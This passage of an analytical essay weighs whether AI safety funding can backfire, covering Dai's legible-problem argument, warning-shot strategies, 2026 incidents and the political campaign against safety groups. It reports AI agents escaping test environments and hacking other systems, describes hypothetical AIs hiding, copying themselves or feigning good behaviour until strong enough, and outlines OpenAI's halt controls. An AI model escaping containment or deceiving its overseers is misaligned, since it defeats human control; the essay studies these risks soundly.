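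He also distinguished between research that fixes a company's own products and general theory. Companies have good reason to pay for product fixes, such as stopping a chatbot from saying racist things, so an outside group may add little. They have much less reason to pay for theory, because their rivals can use it for free. Defunding a group that does theory would therefore prevent more research than defunding one that works on product fixes. However, Barnard's worst case was also a piece of theory, which made an almost safe system profitable.

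He concluded that safety research should continue while its value is uncertain, because stopping a research programme is easier than starting one. A commenter replied that stopping is often harder once people earn their living from the work, especially if outsiders can't easily judge it. Karnofsky had made much the same complaint about charities in 2009. The four losses between 2022 and 2025 suggest that both views are partly right, since organisations do close, but seldom because someone has decided that their work is harmful.

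### Problems that decision-makers can't see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, who had questioned Karnofsky's proposal in 2012, called a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. They are unlikely to release a system while such a problem remains unsolved, but they may well release one with an illegible problem because they don't know that anything is wrong.

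It follows, Dai argued, that solving the visible problems can do harm. It brings the release date forward and leaves less time for the hidden ones. Suppose the visible problems need 60 researcher-years of work and the hidden ones need 40. With ten people on the visible problems and five on the hidden ones, the company releases its system after six years, and researchers have done 30 of the 40 years of hidden work. A donor can then pay for five more people:

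- If they join the visible side, release comes after four years, with only 20 of the 40 years done.
- If they join the hidden side, release still comes after six years, and the hidden problems are solved in the fourth.

Dai thought that making a hidden problem visible was almost as good as solving it, because the problem would then block release. He added that a group working on a hidden problem should consider moving on once decision-makers notice it, since the work could then do more harm than good. Organisations rarely do this, because they have staff and funding for the old problem.

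His examples of visible problems included a model that says it wants human extinction and one that helps terrorists build biological weapons. He was reluctant to give examples of hidden problems, since people who couldn't see a problem would dismiss it. A few days later he listed some in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, including the concentration of power after AGI arrives, the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the danger of relying on AI for safety research if it is bad at philosophy.

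Several readers doubted that visible problems block release. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected companies to release a system even if shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. Dai answered that his argument would still apply to whichever problems do block release. The argument then still holds but matters less, because if few problems block release, little safety work can do this kind of harm. In the example above, if competition forces a release after three years regardless, five more people working on visible problems solve more of them without reducing the time available for hidden ones.

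Dai also anticipated a reply, based on Christiano's defence of RLHF, that researchers may have to solve a visible problem before they can make progress on a hidden one. He thought they should still ask whether even less visible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. One reader suggested that most philosophical problems could wait until after AGI, provided that people could still correct it. Another was suspicious of Dai's claim about release dates and worried instead that work on visible problems, especially RLHF, often makes the hidden ones worse.

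Much of the disagreement was about which problems are visible, and to whom. A reader recalled that in 2023 Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, had described choosing problems that AI companies were not yet working on. Researchers like him may agree with Dai's principle and think they already follow it. A donor could apply the principle by asking whether a company would both delay a release over the problem and pay for the solution itself. If so, a charity has little reason to fund the work.

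### When only careful companies adopt safety measures

Dai feared that safety research would speed up release. In 2026, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that it could slow down the careful companies. Without regulation, safety measures are optional, so careful companies lose time adopting them while reckless ones ignore them. A company that gets ahead attracts more investment and has better AI to help with its research, so its lead grows. The leading companies then end up more reckless than if the safety research had never happened.

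If safeguards add 10% to the careful company's development time, it will be a little over three months behind after three years, or about eight months behind if they add 30%. The writer's example of a financial penalty was Anthropic, which the US government had designated a supply-chain risk, preventing federal contractors from using its products. The proposed remedy was to spend more on lobbying and policy, if possible without cutting research.

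The writer thought the weakest premise was that caution slows a company down, and admitted that the leading companies had similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. Customers may also pay more for a reliable product. The argument applies mainly to research that gives careful companies more to do. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) treats the cost of safety as a tax, and argues that the higher the tax, the more reason developers have to avoid it. Its extreme example is a rule against building anything stronger than the AI of 2010. Following the rule would be safe, but so costly that many developers would ignore it. By the same reasoning, research that makes a safeguard cheaper reduces the disadvantage careful companies face against reckless ones.

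Regulators also need safety research, because a law can't sensibly require companies to test for a dangerous ability if nobody has developed a reliable test. The argument therefore supports funding policy work alongside research rather than defunding research altogether.

### Accidents as warnings

The oldest version of the argument dates from May 2010, when a LessWrong reader feared that the Singularity Institute's warnings might prevent an early "AI Chernobyl" and the strict regulation that would follow it. The reader worried that people might then grow complacent and allow a large accident later.

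A commenter asked what kind of AI disaster could be big enough to draw attention without wiping out humanity. A reader imagined an AI that takes over an isolated military base and then underestimates a general's willingness to use nuclear weapons. Someone else found this implausible because a clever AI would hide or copy itself onto other computers. The reader answered, correctly, that an AI could be smarter than any human and still make mistakes. The events of 2026 have since shown that AI can cause alarm long before it can threaten everyone.

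Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne developed the idea further. In one of their scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further research. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means preparing to use an accident to get dangerous research banned.

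Here is an example, with invented figures, of how this could affect an organisation's value. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a warning event and a 20% chance that it leads to lasting regulation, which would lower the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points. The possibility of a warning then reduces the risk by 0.3 points on average. An organisation that cuts the chance of the event to 29% loses 0.01 points of this reduction, which is half the 0.02-point benefit in the earlier worked example. But the same organisation can also help people learn from the accidents it doesn't prevent. If this raises the chance of regulation after an event to 21%, the average reduction is about 0.305 points, and the loss becomes a small gain.

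Deaths from the accident hardly affect this calculation. If the accident would kill 10,000 people, making it one percentage point less likely saves 100 lives on average, whereas cutting extinction risk by 0.01 points saves 800,000. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a distant benefit that may never come. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they don't support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They want more resources for getting effective policy adopted after an accident. On that reading, their proposal gives donors no reason to defund accident prevention, though it might give them a reason to fund something else as well.

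Sterri and Skjelbred also had practical objections. People who profit from AI can describe a small accident as a technical fault they will soon fix, and a very large accident may come too late. There may be no warning if dangerous systems behave well until they are strong enough to stop pretending. And a safety group that did nothing to prevent an accident would find it hard to use that accident convincingly. This last objection is strong, because the group would have destroyed its credibility just when it needed people to listen.

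They preferred to rely on public anger about automation, which is harder to dismiss as a fault. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that unrest over automation has usually delayed new machines without stopping them for good, and that discontented American workers have little influence on Chinese policy.

*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that it is hard to say whether major warnings will come, but that the world is clearly not ready to take full advantage of them. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

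### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Both companies disclosed this, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report in December. The best-known case was the Hugging Face hack in July, which Redwood Research helped OpenAI investigate.

OpenAI responded quickly. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also introduced a review before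 a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

This partly supports Dai. A visible problem did make a company stop, which some of his readers had doubted, and the company started again once it had dealt with the problem. But the September pause lasted only about 11 days, so solving this problem faster could not have taken much time away from researchers. The new controls may also protect against problems that nobody has noticed yet, since they can halt any job, whatever is causing the model to misbehave.

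Governments have moved more slowly. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers under a law the EU passed two years earlier. The incidents gave it a reason to use these powers. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the law.

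By 4 December, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and none had become law. Five months is a short time for legislation, so it is too early to say that the warnings failed, though so far they have changed one company's procedures more than any law.

The incidents are also evidence against the fear that safety groups will prevent useful warnings, since the field had more than 1,000 people by 2025 and the incidents still happened. Safety work may have made the incidents less severe, and a worse accident might have produced a stricter law. But the public learned of these events because the companies detected and disclosed them, and some of the outside investigators OpenAI called in came from a group funded by donations. Without people who can detect an escape and explain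 how serious it was, an accident of this size could easily be mistaken for an ordinary software fault.

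## Damage to credibility and the political campaign against safety groups

An organisation can be right about a danger and still make it harder for others who warn about it to be taken seriously. If its spokesmen sound like cranks, the public may dismiss the danger, and able researchers may avoid the subject for fear of looking foolish. In August 2010, multifoliaterose accused the Singularity Institute of doing this kind of damage. In 2025 and 2026, politicians and commentators in the United States deliberately tried to discredit safety groups by tying their warnings to an unpopular movement.

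### The publicity dispute of August 2010

multifoliaterose was a graduate student in pure mathematics, and he knew many clever people who he wished would take existential risk seriously. Most of those who had heard of Eliezer Yudkowsky did not believe him. multifoliaterose's main example was Yudkowsky's account of what would happen if a meteorite hit him. One colleague, Michael Vassar, would take responsibility for seeing the planet through to safety, and another, Marcello Herreshoff, would have the job of recognising the next Yudkowsky if one turned up. Listeners could easily hear this as a claim that his work mattered more than almost anybody else's, and they had no way to check it.

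Multifoliaterose argued that people keep a rough mental score for each subject, and that a remark that looks like a grab for status lowers the score of everything the speaker supports, whether or not the remark is true. He concluded that donations to the institute were increasing existential risk. He advised donors to withhold their money and tell the institute they would give if its staff became more careful in public.

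Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at the institute, agreed that this kind of harm was a real danger and that the institute had caused some of it, but he thought its net effect on the idea was positive. Vladimir Nesov had pointed out in July that people would have called Friendly AI crazy fifteen years earlier, before the institute existed. He thought the idea sounds strange at first and somebody has to make it respectable, which the institute had begun to do with introductory and scholarly papers.

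Vassar, as multifoliaterose understood him, thought anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be much use. This is a poor answer, because a busy scientist who hears one grandiose claim and declines to read a thousand pages of essays is behaving sensibly, and donors and officials can be useful without being especially rational. Yudkowsky's reply was better. He said he would rather have a few very good allies than many mediocre ones who thought "oh, cool" and did nothing, though he accepted that publicity affects how many people there are to choose from.

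Both sides relied on anecdotes. One commenter quoted several hostile remarks that academics who already cared about existential risk had made about Yudkowsky in the previous few weeks. One academic called him a high-school dropout who had never written a computer program. Yudkowsky replied that he wrote his first at five or six. Another reader had become interested in AI risk only because Yudkowsky's essays on rationality were so good. Some blamed the institute's name, because academics confused it with Singularity University, which charged $25,000 for two months. Yudkowsky had recently deleted a post by Roko, who had defended the institutes in July, and one reader said the affair had significantly lowered their estimate of the institute's chances.

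A rough formula shows what the two sides needed to know:

change in the number of researchers = n × [g × (1 − b) − h × b]

Here n is the number of able people who hear of the organisation, and b is the share of them who would take up the problem without it. The organisation puts off a share h of that group and wins over a share g of the rest. Suppose n is 1,000, g is 2% and h is 50%. If b is 1%, the organisation gains about 20 researchers and loses five. If b is 10%, it gains 18 and loses 50.

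Nesov thought that people seldom arrive at the problem by themselves. If so, b is very small and the institute can do little damage. multifoliaterose could reply that b should include everyone whom a better organisation would have persuaded later. The disagreement then depends on whether such an organisation would have appeared and whether people would still have listened to it.

Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and the praise it received suggests that the institute had done little lasting damage among AI researchers, although a better reputation might have won their attention sooner. The survey in which Yudkowsky's writing got 37 mentions also supports Shulman's view, but it left out the people multifoliaterose was worried about, because they never joined the field.

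### What multifoliaterose took back

That autumn, multifoliaterose listed eight of his own mistakes in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*. He had started posting during the Singularity Summit, when the institute's staff were too busy to reply. He had assumed his critics were arguing in bad faith, written his last two posts while upset, and not shown a draft to anyone who supported the institute. After long conversations with Shulman, he found that he had misread some of its policies and had not known about some of its most valuable activities.

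He also narrowed his claim to Yudkowsky's hope of building a Friendly AI with a dozen people or fewer, in which he had very low confidence. He now thought Yudkowsky's networking and advocacy might do a great deal of good. This was a large concession, since his original complaint had been about the institute's public advocacy.

In February 2014 he added notes to the original posts saying that his picture of the institute had been somewhat unrepresentative, that his concerns were legitimate but less important than he had believed, and that the criticisms did not apply to MIRI as it was in 2014. He never withdrew the general point that a group can discredit its own cause.

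### The attack on effective altruism

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The attacks became much louder the following September. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned and posted a series of warnings about AI that drew 173 million views, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), an analysis for the newsletter Model Republic. Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed finding ways to pace the development of the most advanced AI.

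Within a week, top officials were targeting effective altruism, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax. A Pentagon account posted that the country wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House shared the post. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, called the movement's ideology "dangerous".

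The effective altruism movement is an easy political target. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of its members leaned left and three-quarters were white. Members also tend to be young, male and highly educated, and some have argued for open borders. Forlini reports that the Trump administration opposes regulation because it fears losing ground to China and hurting a stock market that AI shares have pushed up. Attacking the movement lets officials resist regulation without arguing about whether AI is dangerous.

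A memo that circulated in the White House later that month shows how this works. A Trump political adviser from outside the White House wrote it, and Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families" and said they had "built the AI-doom pipeline". The adviser named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, among the people who built the network, and pointed out that Daniela's husband once ran a philanthropy that funded AI safety. He is Holden Karnofsky, who criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012.

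Amodei says he is not a member of the movement, and his sister says she doesn't identify with the term. Their denials are a little hard to accept in full, given how much of Anthropic's early money and staff came from people close to the movement. But the memo doesn't address whether AI might escape human control, and being wrong about shrimp would not make someone wrong about that risk.

A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists say about AI safety is "bullshit". In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in the left-wing magazine *The New Republic*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) accused Silicon Valley's elite of adopting the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Critics on the right call the movement a threat to American industry, but they share Gyauch-Lewis's distrust of a cause that depends so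 heavily on technology fortunes.

### The charge that Anthropic has captured its critics

The critics' best argument is about money. Kevin Bass (2026), a commentator on X, set it out in September and called for a congressional investigation. His argument has four steps:

1. Dustin Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, the foundation through which he and his wife give. By Bass's figures, these were worth $500 million early in 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and they make up most of the foundation's holdings.
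2. Good Ventures is the main funder of the groups that warn about AI and of the wider network to which METR, the non-profit evaluator, belongs.
3. Amodei wants outside evaluators to assess Anthropic's models, and proposes METR for the job.
4. So the evaluators can't afford to harm Anthropic, and the more Anthropic grows, the more money there is for warnings about AI and for the regulation that those warnings encourage.

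Several news outlets and campaign groups published related claims. In a *Washington Examiner* investigation, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) reported that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn about AI. Stan had raised a milder version of the concern in early September, before the campaign began.

The first step is broadly believable because Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. Anyone whose salary depends on a donor with billions of dollars in one company has a conflict of interest over that company, even if nobody mentions it.

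Bass goes too far when he writes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", since METR takes no payment for its evaluations. His conclusion is also hard to test because it fits any finding. If METR finds that Anthropic's models are safe, he can say it is protecting the shares, and if it finds that they are dangerous, he can say it is feeding the alarm that he thinks helps the company. We therefore learn little from his argument about the findings METR has published.

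Some of those findings were awkward for Anthropic, such as METR's criticism of a risk report in May. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) went much further. These cases are strong evidence against the idea of a network that can't risk hurting Anthropic, though they don't prove that every group feels equally free to criticise it.

METR's reliance on Anthropic for model access is a better reason for concern than its funding, because an evaluator will always need the company's models, whereas a foundation can sell its shares in the company once any restrictions on sale end.

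*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, attacks the proposal to require independent evaluators inside AI companies by law. It compares them with the supposedly neutral experts who advised social media companies on disinformation and gained influence over what people could say. Much of its evidence is about the people involved, such as the fact that METR's chief executive has supported open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR's tests work. But the group has a point that such a law would give a few unelected specialists considerable power. The SAFE AI Act, one of the bills in Congress, would instead use government evaluators, who would at least answer to somebody the public can vote out.

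Regulation can also protect large companies from small competitors. If a law required $5 million of testing before each release, the tests for one release would cost 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 25% for a start-up with $20 million. Anthropic could therefore sincerely believe in such a law and still profit from it. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small developers or paying for the tests, though an exemption is risky if a small developer can build a dangerous model.

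If the charge of capture is true, it is a reason to find safety groups other donors but only a weak reason to defund them, because an evaluator with fewer donors would depend even more on the companies it evaluates.

### Who is behind the backlash

Johnston applied the critics' own method to them, using AI tools to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts. He identified dozens of accounts that were attacking safety advocates and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a cult, linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine spiked straight after Coxon's resignation.

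Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House or the AI industry. They included Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two political groups linked to the industry, and Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that pays for some of that political work. Other accounts belonged to people with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who regarded talk of AI's dangers as hype from the companies.

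This is good evidence that people with money at stake helped to spread the attacks. It is weaker evidence of coordination, because a widely discussed resignation would produce a spike even if the critics had never spoken to each other. Johnston also chose accounts that were already promoting the attacks, so we can't tell from his sample what share of all criticism came from the industry. He concedes that many well-funded groups are working hard to publicise AI risk and that people should be sceptical of any powerful interest group. His findings make the two sides look more alike, but don't establish which is right about AI.

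### Tax status and official investigations

Losing tax-exempt status would hurt a US charity badly, since its donors could no longer deduct their gifts. According to Bloomberg Government's *How the Trump Administration Could Target Nonprofits, Explained* (2025), the tax agency, the IRS, usually removes this status only after an audit, which the president and vice-president may not order. A charity can also lose it by failing to file its yearly return three times in a row. In The NonProfit Times' *Threats And Bluster*, a specialist said there had been a lot of threats but no meaningful crackdown on most non-profits.

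The threats became more specific in August 2026, when the *New York Post* reported that Treasury officials were drawing up plans to revoke the status of left-leaning groups and hoped to finish much of the work before the midterm elections. In a letter that the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published on 2 September, lawmakers warned the Treasury that senior officials who ask for an audit of a particular taxpayer can go to prison for up to five years. The letter names three groups (the Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations), none of which is an AI safety group.

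Congressional scrutiny has moved closer to AI safety groups. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in June three House Republicans asked the FBI and the president's science advisers for a briefing on foreign campaigns to slow American AI. In September two more, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, urged the IRS to investigate China-linked money behind opposition to data centres, according to *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026). Groups that campaign for a pause also want to slow American AI, so they have some reason to be nervous, although these requests don't themselves take away any group's funding.

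The administration has affected the government's own safety institute more directly than it has affected the non-profits. If it ever acted against the non-profits, it would probably affect many of them at once, and any organisation that replaced them would face the same treatment.

### Critics who deny the risk and critics who accept it

Roko's argument assumes that unfriendly AI is possible, so it isn't meant for someone who thinks the danger is a hoax. Such a person has no reason to care that defunding a safety group like METR would leave fewer people watching for misaligned AI. They first need evidence about AI, such as the July hacks.

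Some political critics may accept that AI poses some risk but think that losing the race to China would be worse. They can use the same expected-value calculation as everyone else and count it as a large harm when a group's campaigning slows American companies down. This is an argument against campaigns for strict regulation, but it hardly applies to research on making models safer, which the United States could also use in a race.

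Trump's position on AI regulation has shifted. Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) that in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed any robust regulation, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

The other kind of critic accepts that AI is dangerous but doubts the safety groups. These critics include multifoliaterose, Karnofsky in 2012, Habryka in 2023 and some of the people who signed the statement against Anthropic. Roko does address them, but they already accept his premise about the danger and dispute whether the groups reduce it. A politician who quotes their complaints to show that AI is harmless is quoting people who believe it is dangerous.

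### Polls and the midterm elections

Public concern about AI suggests that bad publicity has not ruined the cause. Forlini reports a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling in which AI's importance to the public rose more in one week of September than in the previous year.

Safety groups can take only some of the credit for public worry about AI. Coxon had worked for an AI company, and the summer's hacks and the warnings from company leaders would have frightened people even without the non-profits. Forlini notes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its attacks. The attacks clearly did not calm the public, but there was so much other news in those weeks that nobody can tell whether they made people more worried.

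The November elections were a second test. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, that pro-safety groups did well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Candidates of both parties talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Voters who dislike data centres are useful allies for a group worried about extinction, but they may not accept its argument.

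The results are decent evidence that association with safety groups did not make candidates lose, but weak evidence that the groups' visibility won anyone a seat. A large swing to the Democrats would have helped the candidates these groups backed if many of them were Democrats.

The campaign may still do harm by turning AI safety into a partisan issue. In the 2010 discussion, Yudkowsky expected to have little effect on Congress, and a commenter suggested that the subject's strangeness might help because neither party had a position on it yet. Lawmakers from both parties now worry about AI, but the White House has spent months describing the people who warned about it as left-wing fanatics. Any bill the new Congress passes will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.
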